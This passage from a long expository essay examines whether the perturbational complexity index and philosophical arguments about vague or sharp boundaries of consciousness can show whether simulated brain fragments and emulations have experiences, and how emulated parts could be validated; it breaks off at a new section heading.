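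Researchers can also measure the complexity of spontaneous EEG, which is easier because it needs no pulse. But noise, muscle activity and unconnected groups of neurons can make spontaneous activity look complex. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* adds that similar patterns of activity can occur in conscious and unconscious conditions, and that a pulse shows how activity spreads through the system.

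### Counting patterns

The compression step uses an algorithm by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv that reads a string of digits from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase continues until it can't be copied from earlier digits. As *Entropy and Complexity Tools Across Scales in Neuroscience* explains, a string that needs few phrases is repetitive and easy to compress.

Here are two strings of 16 digits with eight ones each:

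- 0101010101010101 splits into 0 · 1 · 01010101010101, which is 3 phrases. After the first two digits, the algorithm can produce the rest by repeatedly copying the digit two places back.
- 0110100111000101 splits into 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 111 · 000 · 101, which is 7 phrases. The last phrase has appeared before, but the string ends there and the algorithm counts what is left.

For a grid with $L$ entries, a share $p$ of ones and $c$ phrases, the score is

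$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}, \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H$ is 1 when half the entries are ones and falls towards 0 as ones become very rare or very common. Dividing by $H$ makes the score depend more on how the ones are arranged than on how many there are.

In both strings $L$ is 16 and $H$ is 1, so the scores are 3 × 4/16 = 0.75 and 7 × 4/16 = 1.75. A random string's score approaches 1 only when the string is very long, and the formula gives scores that are too high for strings as short as these. An alternating string of 1,600 digits would still have 3 phrases but would score only 0.02. Because the score depends on the size of the grid as well as the pattern, a score from a few electrodes isn't directly comparable with one from thousands of places in a human cortex.

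### Validation in people

In the 2013 study, 32 healthy volunteers scored between 0.44 and 0.67 while awake. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 in deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. Two patients with locked-in syndrome scored as high as healthy, awake people, while six patients in a vegetative state scored no higher than 0.31.

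Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on a larger benchmark group of 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could all say whether they had been conscious. The group included people who were conscious but disconnected from their surroundings, as in a dream. A single cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. Lutkenhoff (2020) reports that the benchmark contained 540 sets of measurements and that the cut-off was 0.31, which researchers compare with a person's highest score.

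Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best for the benchmark group, which partly explains its perfect accuracy there. Patients who couldn't communicate provided a more independent test. The index classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious. Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state also had high scores.

Those nine patients can't report whether they were conscious. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that they may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't reveal. That interpretation is reasonable because the patients have human brains that were conscious before the injury, and the index had produced no false positives in other human brains. Neither reason applies to a high score from a piece of tissue or a program.

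Even in people, PCI gives little information about what an experience is like. According to *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, psilocybin didn't significantly change PCI, although it can change experience profoundly. The calculation also doesn't distinguish a pleasant dream from terror under ketamine.

### Stimulating slices

In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks* (2017), D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues adapted the index to 0.4-millimetre-thick slices of ferret visual cortex. They sent a 0.1-millisecond current pulse through the deep layers about every ten seconds and recorded from 16 electrodes. They built the grid from the neurons' firing instead of EEG, then used the same compression count and normalisation.

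The untreated slices produced the slow oscillation of deep sleep. A pulse made the neurons fire, but they soon fell silent together, which cut short the chain of effects. D'Andola and colleagues then added noradrenaline and carbachol, a drug that acts like acetylcholine, to shift the slices towards waking-like activity. The pulse's effects lasted longer and the complexity score rose. Kainate, which makes neurons more excitable, raised the score less, so greater excitability alone didn't explain the increase.

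Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, made the activity more irregular by also cooling the slices slightly and lowering the calcium in the fluid. The average score in 20 slices rose from 0.10 to 0.14. When they gradually blocked fast inhibition, the neurons became more synchronised and the score fell, and at the highest dose it was lower than in untreated slices.

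Even the waking-like slices scored less than half the human cut-off of 0.31. But this isn't evidence that they were unconscious, because the slice and human scales differ. The slice version uses 16 electrodes instead of thousands of estimated sources, and a different signal and statistical test. The response also takes longer to develop, and in some conditions its complexity levelled off only about 0.6 seconds after the pulse. The number of pulses affects the result too. In one set of slices, Barbero-Castillo and colleagues got 0.092 with 15 pulses and 0.084 with 100.

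Cultures of separated neurons grown on a chip have less structure than slices. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues treated such cultures with carbachol to suppress their sleep-like rhythm. The cultures' spontaneous activity became much more complex, but their PCI increased only moderately. The researchers suggest that a complex response may also require suitable wiring, such as strong lateral connections and feedback loops. If so, a simulated network with generic wiring could fire irregularly, as waking cortex does, and still have a low PCI.

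### Scores from simulations

Barbero-Castillo and colleagues also simulated a slice as a sheet of 2,500 neurons. Four fifths were excitatory and the rest inhibitory, and each connected only to nearby cells. They switched the sheet from sleep-like to waking-like activity by blocking the potassium leak, which imitates an effect of acetylcholine and noradrenaline. They then computed the score from 20 virtual electrodes.

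| System | Sleep-like or unconscious | Waking-like or conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people (range) | 0.12–0.31 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Ferret slices (average) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Simulated slice (average) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The simulated slice closely matched the living ones, and its score also fell when the researchers weakened fast inhibition. But they stimulated the living slices at one place, so the effects had to spread, whereas they gave every neuron in the simulation extra current for 40 milliseconds. The simulated score is therefore weaker evidence of whether a local disturbance can affect the rest of the network, which is half of what PCI is meant to measure.

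In 2023 Jennifer Goldman, Alain Destexhe and their colleagues applied PCI to a model of the whole human cortex. The model describes each of several dozen regions by the average activity of an excitatory and an inhibitory population, rather than simulating individual neurons. It links the regions according to scans of human nerve fibres. They controlled the model's state through adaptation, the tendency of neurons to fire less after they have been active. Strong adaptation produced slow waves, and weak adaptation produced waking-like activity. When they gave one region a pulse, the effects spread further in the waking-like state and PCI was higher.

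Nobody seems to have published a complexity score for the Blue Brain column or the Potjans and Diesmann column. Either column would probably score higher when firing irregularly than in a slow-wave state, as the simulated slice did. The size of the difference would depend on the column's wiring and on how the modeller stimulated it.

### What a matching score shows

The score depends only on the pattern of activity after a pulse. An accurate simulation of a slice reproduces that pattern, so it will get the same score as the slice whether or not it has any experience.

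Suppose one researcher thinks that programs can have experiences and another thinks that only living tissue can. Both expect an accurate simulation to match the tissue's complexity score, so a match supports the claim that the simulation is accurate but gives neither researcher a reason to change their mind.

It is also a fairly weak test of accuracy, because different patterns can have similar scores. In the simulated slice's sleep-like state, activity normally travelled across the sheet in waves, and the score was 0.08. When Barbero-Castillo and colleagues increased fast inhibition by 90%, the waves stayed within small areas, but the score was 0.09, with an uncertainty of 0.02.

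If we assume that some simulations can have experiences, then under Sandberg's precautionary rule we should treat the simulated slice like a living slice in the same state. The complexity score is then as informative about the simulation as about the tissue. But nobody knows which score, if any, indicates experience in a slice, so the assumption doesn't make the score much more informative.

Under integrated information theory, the perturbational complexity index (PCI) could be misleading. Integrated information (Φ) is a property of the computer's hardware, so a living slice and its simulation could have the same PCI but very different Φ.

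### The calibration problem

Bayne and colleagues proposed using PCI and related measures to look for islands of awareness in isolated hemispheres, extracted brains and organoids. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen replied with two objections in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020).

Experience has more than one dimension. Cecconi and colleagues accept that high complexity seems necessary for experience, but see no evidence that it is sufficient. Experience may also require a first-person point of view and a sense of being in the present. They add that suffering seems to require a sense that the experience is one's own, which a complexity score doesn't measure.

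In *From Complexity to Consciousness*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini answer the charge that they reduce experience to a number by distinguishing a marker from a definition. Crying is a marker of pain, but pain doesn't consist in crying. Similarly, a single number could indicate experience even if experience has many dimensions. This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't show that the marker stays reliable outside the brains in which researchers tested it. A marker can occur without what it usually indicates, as when someone plays a recording of crying and no one is in pain.

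The other objection is about calibration. Cecconi and colleagues imagine doctors who use body temperature as an index of health. A woman at rest with a temperature of 40°C is ill, but many healthy birds are about that warm, so applying the human range to them would wrongly classify them as sick. Similarly, a PCI of 0.2 would indicate unconsciousness in a person but might not in a slice. We can find the right range for birds by checking which ones are sick, but an island of awareness by definition provides no report or behaviour to check against.

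Bayne and colleagues agree that slice scores aren't directly comparable with human ones. They make three further points in defence of their approach:

- Anyone who thinks that animals are conscious already relies on markers that researchers validated in people.
- Hemispheres, extracted brains and organoids contain neurons, so we can set aside the worry that experience depends on the material.
- Complexity helps to explain why experience is both unified and rich, which gives it more support than a bare correlation would.

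The comparison with animals is of limited help. Animals wake, sleep and react to anaesthetics, so researchers can recalibrate a measure for each species. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes rats whose responses to electrical stimulation were more varied and widespread while awake than under propofol or sevoflurane. A slice can switch between sleep-like and waking-like activity, but no behaviour accompanies the switch.

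The point about neurons doesn't apply to simulations. Bayne and colleagues contrast living tissue with artificial intelligence that runs on silicon. The third point could apply, but only if the right interactions are enough to give a simulated network a unified and rich experience. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether they are.

Bayne and colleagues had earlier drawn a more hopeful argument from the history of thermometers. Early researchers needed an accurate thermometer to understand heat, but had to understand heat to know whether a thermometer was accurate. They solved this problem by improving their thermometers and their understanding together. Consciousness researchers might likewise extend their measures in small steps to harder cases. But thermometer builders could compare several instruments on the same water, whereas every instrument available for a simulated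 column measures activity, and none can show independently that the activity comes with experience.

### Simple systems with high scores

A program with almost no internal interaction can score very high, though nobody would conclude that it is more conscious than a person. For example, a program could store a fixed, random-looking table of ones and zeros and play it through its outputs whenever it receives a pulse. Its response is identical every time, so averaging leaves the pattern intact, and if the table is large, the score will be close to 1.

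According to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, a score of 1 corresponds to a random or completely segregated system, and ordinary waking consciousness has an intermediate score. Researchers can reasonably assume that a complex response in a living cortex comes from areas that influence one another, because a cortex contains no stored table. A modeller can check whether the same is true of a simulation by looking at how the program works, but can't tell from the score alone.

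Goldman's model is a more realistic case. It has a few dozen regions, each described by a handful of equations, and its PCI rises and falls with its simulated state, as a person's does. Few people would think it becomes conscious. Anyone who does has to explain why a model with no individual neurons should be a better candidate for experience than the Blue Brain column.

Simulations can also inflate the score in a way that experiments on living tissue can't. A modeller can save the state of a network and run it twice with the same random noise, once with a pulse and once without. In many recurrent networks, a few extra spikes soon change the timing of most later ones. The difference between the two runs would then look random and widespread, and could score very high. Averaging over many runs with different starting states and different noise removes most of this effect and makes the test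 more like the one used on living tissue.

### Low scores and missed experience

A low score doesn't prove safety either. The index missed two minimally conscious patients even though it was designed for human brains. Casali and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate if the pulse lands on damaged cortex, and that the pulse must be strong enough to produce a clear response. In a simulation, a badly placed pulse or too few virtual electrodes could also make the score inaccurate.

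Bayne and colleagues suggest that organoids' experiences, if they have any, might depend on patterns of activity that human brains don't produce. If so, testing organoids for human-like complexity could produce both false positives and false negatives. The same errors could occur when testing an inaccurate simulation.

The difference in scales makes false reassurance especially likely. A laboratory that applied the human cut-off would classify all of Barbero-Castillo's slices as unconscious, whatever drugs were in the fluid, and the simulated slice too. Because the result would be the same for both states, the laboratory could learn nothing about either from it.

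### Using the score as a warning sign

A laboratory might still use PCI to decide when a simulation needs a closer look. To make the score useful, researchers would have to do at least the following:

1. Find the normal range for tissue of the same type and size. They could stimulate a small block of cortex in an animal that is awake, asleep and anaesthetised, using the same electrodes each time, and repeat the test after isolating the block.
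2. Test the simulation in the same way, with a local pulse, virtual electrodes in the same positions, and enough runs to average out the noise.
3. Compare the simulation with networks that almost nobody thinks are conscious, such as a purely one-way circuit or a device that replays a stored response. If these also score high, an alarm means little.
4. Decide before the test which score will trigger a review, and don't treat lower scores as permission to stop looking.

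In 2024 Hönigsperger and colleagues carried out part of the first step in mice. They recorded responses to stimulation within one area of cortex and across several areas. The responses lasted long and spread widely only when the mice were awake, and their complexity was similar at both scales. This suggests that recordings from a small area can show whether an animal is awake. But the area was part of a whole brain, so its complexity doesn't show that it would have experiences on its own.

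If the measure is well calibrated, a high score would mean that the simulated column responds like the same block of cortex in a waking animal. Many modellers aim for that, so an alarm based on the score would go off in much ordinary research on waking cortex. It would be more informative in a project that relies on a sleep-like state for safety, because a sudden rise would show that the state had changed. Checking whether the neurons still fall silent together is simpler and would often detect the same change.

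The pulse has a clearer advantage when modellers join several parts, because they can stimulate one column and see whether the effects reach the others and take different forms there, which spontaneous firing doesn't reveal. Stimulating simulated tissue can't give a patient a seizure, so they can repeat the test after every new connection. With a model of an entire human cortex, they could also simulate the scalp electrodes and apply the human procedure and cut-off directly. The index therefore becomes easier to interpret as modellers progress from small fragments to more complete emulations.

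## Is there a sharp point at which experience begins?

No measure of a circuit's activity can yet show where experience starts, and there may be no exact point where it does. In a thought experiment, a modeller takes a simulated column that has no experiences and joins it to the rest of a simulated brain one connection at a time, until the finished brain does have experiences. If a single connection could never make the difference, the finished brain would have no experiences either. So either one connection does make the difference, or at some stage it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that the model has experiences. Philosophers call this a sorites series, from the Greek word for a heap, because the same puzzle arises when someone builds a heap one grain at a time.

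Most of the intermediate forms in evolution have died out, but every intermediate version of an emulation can exist in software. A modeller can save the model after adding any connection and run that version thousands of times.

The modeller can also add the connections in many orders, for example by joining the thalamus first or distant cortical areas first. Even if there is a sharp boundary, each order may cross it at a different connection.

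### Arguments for a sharp boundary

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares experience to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. He argues roughly as follows that no system can be a borderline case of consciousness:

1. If something is a borderline case of a word, some description of it would show any competent speaker why. For example, in some contexts a height of 5 feet 10 inches makes someone a borderline case of "tall".
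2. We can conceive of a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without experience, even if no such being could exist.
3. A physical description of a partly connected column therefore can't show that the column is a borderline case, because a speaker can conceive of something that fits the description and plainly has no experience.
4. Describing the column's feelings doesn't help, because a faint feeling is still a feeling.

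Michael Antony reached the same conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) by asking what it takes to conceive of a borderline case. We can conceive of borderline baldness by picturing men with less and less hair. Antony thinks there is nothing comparable to vary in the case of consciousness. A point of view won't work because having one already implies being conscious, and brain structure won't work because our concept of consciousness doesn't specify which structures matter. Simon thinks the conditions Antony states are too weak, and that a stricter reading might imply that even "bald" isn't vague.

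Antony argued in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, common versions of functionalism are false, and so are versions of its rivals that appeal to complex physical properties. Most worries about simulated columns rest on functionalism, so someone who accepts both Antony's argument and a sharp boundary has less reason to worry about them.

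### Arguments for borderline cases

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline cases. He argues that the first two options don't avoid the question of whether there is a sharp line. For example, someone who thinks every particle is conscious still has to say which combinations of particles are conscious subjects, including whether a partly connected column is one.

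His main argument against a sharp line is that experience probably depends on something that comes in small steps. Baldness depends on the amount of hair, so no single hair separates bald people from everyone else. Scientific theories similarly tie experience to things such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. These theories don't explain why one exact amount would be enough and slightly less would not.

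Defenders of a sharp line can reply that gradual changes sometimes have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes or the Blue Brain column switches from synchronous to asynchronous activity. But Schwitzgebel points out that even freezing has intermediate stages when examined closely. He also poses a dilemma for the sharp line. If the start of experience is a big change, many other properties should change with it, but evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and fetal development doesn't show such a jump in every case. If little else changes, experience can switch on while everything it supposedly depends on or affects stays nearly the same.

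Alternatively, the first experience might be tiny, like a first penny for someone who had no money. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have only that much. A lizard can tell many things apart by sight, so if it has visual experience, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same reasoning applies to a column of touch cortex that responds differently to different patterns of touch. The simplest possible systems are the natural candidates for the simplest possible experience, which leads towards the view that nearly everything is conscious.

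Schwitzgebel grants that nobody can imagine what a borderline state of consciousness is like. But he thinks it is incoherent to demand that we imagine it, because there isn't definitely anything it is like to be in such a state. Similarly, a child's inability to picture 3*i* sheep doesn't show that imaginary numbers make no sense.

His argument is stronger if experience depends on ordinary physical or functional organisation, as most people who worry about simulations assume. He acknowledges that the argument also works in reverse, so someone who is certain that experience begins at a sharp point can instead reject the assumption that it depends on such organisation. A materialist could also stipulate an exact requirement, such as a workspace of at least 1,204 neurons. This is consistent, but it's hard to see why 1,203 wouldn't be enough.

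Whether experience begins at a sharp point makes little practical difference to a laboratory. Some philosophers hold that even "bald" has an exact cut-off that nobody can know. If the same is true of "conscious", one particular connection takes an emulation across the threshold, but the modeller can't find out which one.

Borderline cases also need not come early in the series. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) points out that experience might arise gradually and still appear late, if it depends on something sophisticated such as working memory. In that case a column, and many much larger fragments, could be clearly without experience.

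David Papineau defends a different kind of indeterminacy, in the meaning of the word "conscious". If a language has a word for whale oil, and traders bring in a petroleum product that looks and works the same, there may be no answer to whether the old word covers the new product, even though what the product is made of is perfectly definite. Papineau thinks the meaning of "conscious" similarly doesn't settle whether it refers to a biological property or a functional one. The two always occur together in people, but a simulation might have only the functional one. So, on his view, even a complete and accurate emulation could be an indeterminate case. Schwitzgebel doubts this, because he thinks the word picks out one obvious property that our experiences share.

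### Tye's attempt to have both

Michael Tye finds both sets of arguments convincing. In his 2021 book he tries to reconcile them with a property he calls consciousness*, which every fundamental particle has and which is sharp, since nothing can have it partly. A brain state becomes an experience when it inherits this property from its parts, which happens only if the state represents something and is ready to guide action and deliberation. Borderline cases arise because representation is vague. When Schwitzgebel discussed the book in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye replied in the comments that such cases are borderline with respect to what one experiences.

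On Tye's view, the particles in a computer have consciousness* whatever program it runs, and this alone is no reason for concern. Tye denies that rocks and trees are conscious, because they have no states of the right kind. An isolated column that guides no action would probably not be conscious either, for the same reason.

The proposal doesn't clearly solve the problem. According to a review of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, it can be vague whether parts form a state ready to guide action, so the point at which they pass on consciousness* looks as arbitrary as any other sharp line. The philosopher P. D. Magnus raised another difficulty in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. If some particles lacked the property, swapping them into your body one at a time would create a new sorites series.

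The review suggests we could accept that consciousness is vague. In the nineteenth century, many people would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought life required a vital force. Biologists have since abandoned that idea, and viruses now seem a fair example of borderline life. Our certainty that experience is all or nothing might similarly come from an old belief that it is separate from the physical world.

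### Degrees and dimensions

A property can come in degrees without having borderline cases. Simon accepts that experience can be more or less intense and denies only that it can be indeterminate whether there is any. *Degrees of Consciousness* (Lee, 2023) argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is right, and that most theories imply it does. Integrated information theory is one example, because its measure of consciousness, Φ, comes in degrees.

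Others think degrees of consciousness make no sense. According to the blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a person can be only partly awake, but there is still definitely something it is like to be partly awake. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, reply that it does make sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. Some of the disagreement may come from using one word for two things. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee separates what makes a being feel any way at all from what it feels like to be that being. The second can vary in richness, whether or not the first has degrees.

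In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen criticised the common practice of ranking states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness by "level" of consciousness. A sighted person is conscious of more things than a blind person without being more conscious. They proposed describing these states along several dimensions, including which kinds of content can enter experience and how far the person can use that content to think and act. A vivid dream might then rank above drowsiness on one dimension and below it on another.

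Brain fragments are hard to rank on a single scale of consciousness. An isolated visual cortex might have detailed content that it can't use for anything, while a small midbrain circuit might have one strong feeling and almost no other content. Ranking them by how conscious they are would leave out this difference in feeling, which matters most for welfare.

### Three meanings of "slightly conscious"

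If a laboratory tells an ethics committee that its column is "at most slightly conscious", it could mean any of three things.

| | Low probability | Low degree | Indeterminate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it means | The column probably has no experience, but it might | The column has experience, but not much | No fact settles whether the column has experience |
| Could better evidence settle the matter? | Yes, in principle | It could show how much experience there is | No |
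| What people owe the column | Precautions that reflect the risk | Definite but limited consideration | Partly a matter for decision |

If the column has only a low probability of experience, the precautions guard against a harm that may not exist, and new evidence could show that they were unnecessary or far too weak. If the column certainly has a little experience, the laboratory already has to weigh its interests against the value of the research. Its suffering could still be severe, since a system with very narrow awareness might experience nothing except pain.

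Indeterminate cases are harder. Simon suggests that whether a being can have borderline moral status probably depends on whether it can be borderline conscious. If a column can be borderline conscious, a laboratory won't be able to discover what it owes one, and people will have to choose a policy, much as they choose a legal age of adulthood. Because there is no fact about whether such a column feels anything, their choice can be sensible or foolish but not factually mistaken.

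Real models could well include borderline cases. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel notes that an artificial system could make information available to some of its processes and not others, or ignite only partly. Modellers who connect brain areas gradually might build such a system.

### An example with invented numbers

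Probability and degree can go into a single sum. Suppose that a run of a whole-brain emulation has a probability of 0.3 of involving suffering, and give that suffering a weight of 1. Suppose that a run of an isolated column has a probability of 0.0001, and that its suffering would have a weight of only 0.01. For $N$ runs with probability $p$ and weight $w$, the expected weight is

$$N \times p \times w.$$

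One whole-brain run has an expected weight of 0.3 and one column run has an expected weight of 0.000001, so 300,000 column runs have the same total expected weight as one whole-brain run. A researcher could plausibly exceed that number, since testing every combination of four values for each of ten settings takes 1,048,576 runs.

None of these inputs comes from evidence, and changing them changes the answer a great deal:

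| Assumption about the column | Probability | Weight | Runs that match one whole-brain run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 300,000 |
| Experience ten times as likely | 0.001 | 0.01 | 30,000 |
| Experience a hundred times less likely | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 30 million |
| Weight in proportion to neurons (31,000 against a mouse's 70 million) | 0.0001 | 0.00044 | 6.8 million |
| Equal weight for every subject | 0.0001 | 1 | 3,000 |

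The figures in the table are for runs of equal length. If the whole-brain run lasts an hour and each column run lasts a second, every figure in the last column is 3,600 times higher.

Doubts about functionalism matter little to this comparison. Suppose the probabilities for a column and a whole brain already include a 50% chance that no simulation can have experiences. Removing that doubt would double both probabilities, so 300,000 column runs would still match one whole-brain run.

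Copies of one column also share the same organisation, so if one copy can suffer, the others very probably can too. If each of the 300,000 runs had an independent chance of suffering, about 30 would involve suffering. If either all the runs involve suffering or none do, there is a 99.99% chance of no harm and a 0.01% chance of harm with a total weight of 3,000, as much as 3,000 whole-brain runs that definitely involve suffering. The expected weight is 0.3 in both cases. Runs with different settings are less closely linked, especially if some settings produce waking-like activity and others produce slow waves.

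### Objections to the sum

One objection is that the inputs are arbitrary, since the answers in the table differ by a factor of 10,000 and nobody has good grounds for choosing between them. A laboratory therefore can't use the calculation to prove that its columns are safer than someone else's whole brain. But the calculation does show that a small risk per run isn't enough to settle which is safer, because the number of runs counts as much as the probability.

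Tiny probabilities can also dominate the calculation. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a computer suffers whenever it adds two numbers, again with a weight of 0.01. Then 30 trillion additions would matter as much as the whole-brain run, and a modern graphics processor can do that many within seconds. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, so many people want to ignore probabilities below some level.

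Ignoring small probabilities is dangerous when the risks are independent. If 300,000 workers each face a one-in-10,000 chance of injury, about 30 will probably be hurt. With copies of one column, the chance of any harm is still about one in 10,000 after 300,000 runs because the risks are shared, so ignoring it is easier to defend. But if the column can suffer after all, the laboratory has caused an enormous amount of suffering.

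People also disagree about whether larger brains should count for more. One argument for weighting by size is that a large brain does more things at once. Another comes from a thought experiment Nick Bostrom discussed in 2006, in which an insulator divides every wire lengthwise in a computer that runs a mind, leaving two thinner computers that do the same work side by side. If this doesn't double the amount of experience, each half must count for half as much as the original. Bostrom thinks the split does create a second mind, because the halves can no longer affect each other.

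One argument against weighting by neuron count is that pain may fill a small animal's whole awareness however few neurons produce it. Few people think a person's suffering matters more because their head is larger. Weighting by neurons would also make an African elephant count three times as much as a human, almost entirely because of the neurons in its cerebellum. But treating every subject equally is odd too, because cutting one brain into two working halves would double its moral weight. The example's weight of 0.01 is a compromise that supporters of neither view have reason to accept.

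The sum also cannot represent an indeterminate case. A modeller could give a borderline column a weight of one half, but that would be a decision about how to treat the column, and no measurement could correct it.

### A cut-off for precautions

A laboratory could avoid the sum by requiring precautions only when the probability of suffering reaches some level, say one in 1,000. Birch's category of sentience candidates works similarly, though without a number. This rule always requires precautions for the whole brain in the example, but not for the column or for additions on a graphics processor, however often they run.

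The probability that triggers a review is arbitrary. As the modeller adds connections, the estimated probability of experience might rise from 0.000999 to 0.001, and a single synapse would then trigger a review. The threshold can still be useful without marking the start of experience, just as a speed limit is useful although nothing special happens to a car at exactly that speed.

A more serious fault is that a cut-off ignores the number of runs. A column with an estimated probability of experience of 0.0009 could run a billion times without review, while one at 0.0011 would need a review before its first run. The laboratory could also limit the total number of unreviewed runs, but it would have little evidence for choosing that limit either.

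## Can an emulated part be checked without building the whole?

Sandberg's rule, to judge a simulated part by its living counterpart, assumes the simulation is accurate. A laboratory that starts with parts would therefore like to check each one before joining it to others. This works fairly well for a part with known inputs and a known function, such as a fly's motion detectors. A block of cortex is much harder to check, because most of its input comes from regions the model leaves out.

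### What a check involves

To check a part, a researcher gives the model and the living tissue the same inputs and compares their outputs. The researcher also has to make the same interventions in both, such as silencing one type of cell or adding a drug, because an emulation should behave "for the same reasons a real brain does", as the Allen Institute put it in May 2026. Two circuits might produce the same rhythm but rely on different cells to set the pace, so silencing one of those cells in both circuits would stop the rhythm in only one. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that a smaller intervention, injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons, can shift their timing in ways that reveal how strongly they are connected.

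Researchers haven't agreed on how closely an emulation has to match the original. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on wiring diagrams, says some of his colleagues would settle for the right activity and others insist on accurate biophysics. Zanichelli and colleagues compared 12 landmark simulations on ten aspects of biological fidelity. Most modelled the connections well, but few had been validated much against behaviour.

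### The boundary problem

If a simulated slice matches a living one, the model is accurate for slices. But it might respond wrongly to signals that the same tissue would receive inside a brain and doesn't receive in a dish.

To test the part under normal conditions, the modeller needs its normal inputs. Nobody has recorded all the fibres that enter even a small block of cortex, and even a complete recording wouldn't be enough. Suppose a living block sends a signal to the thalamus and gets one back 20 milliseconds later. If the modeller replays that return signal to a simulated block, the simulated block gets the same input whatever it sent. In a brain, the block's errors would change the signals it gets back, but the test leaves out this effect. The problem is worse for interventions, because silencing some of the block's cells would change the thalamus's signals, and the recording doesn't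 contain the changed ones.

The retina largely avoids the problem because it receives so little input from the brain. Some other circuits might avoid it too. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) reports that activity in a fly's brain is best described by small, nearly independent groups of neurons, so that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. A modeller who separated these groups would lose little. But this result comes from an analysis of the wiring and still has to be tested by stimulating real neurons. Isolating a cortical column is also very different, because it severs most of the synapses its neurons normally have.

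### Different circuits with the same output

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that drives the muscles of a lobster's stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 circuits.

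Prinz and colleagues then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if it was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested. Even among circuits that matched a chosen one to within 10% on every measure, most synapses varied over the whole range.

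So a modeller who adjusts a circuit until its rhythm matches a lobster's could end up with any of several hundred thousand circuits. Newer models can also produce the rhythm with widely different parameters. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. According to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), the rhythm tolerates changes in synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels. This makes emulation harder, because electron microscopes map synapses much better than channels.

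Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show that real circuits are built with such different parameters. Some experimental support for the idea comes from studies, cited by Goaillard et al. (2009), in which membrane currents and synaptic strengths varied several-fold between neurons of the same type. The objection matters less for validation, because even if every lobster had identical synapses, a modeller who matched the rhythm still wouldn't know which of the 452,516 circuits the lobsters had.

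Artificial networks have the same problem. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and found that networks with similar performance could work in very different ways internally. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike. Testing a simulated circuit on harder tasks might therefore confirm that its activity is right, but not its connection strengths.

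### What a microprocessor shows about statistics

Modellers often compare a simulation with tissue by measuring firing rates, correlations and rhythms. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried such measures on a system that engineers understand completely. They recorded an accurate simulation of a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers while it started three games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. They treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike.

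The chip's activity looked surprisingly like a brain's. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, different regions had their own rhythms, and some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the examples shown was directly involved in setting it. Removing transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some of the rest were essential to only one game, but they perform simple operations that many programs use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong* because only that game failed without it.

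If a microprocessor can produce brain-like statistics, a simulated column that reproduces a real column's statistics may still work quite differently. But the simulated chip ran the games accurately even though the standard analyses failed to explain how it worked. Someone can copy a system without understanding it if they know its connections and how each element behaves. Engineers knew both for the chip, but even a perfect wiring diagram of neurons leaves out much of how each cell behaves.

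### Predictions in flies

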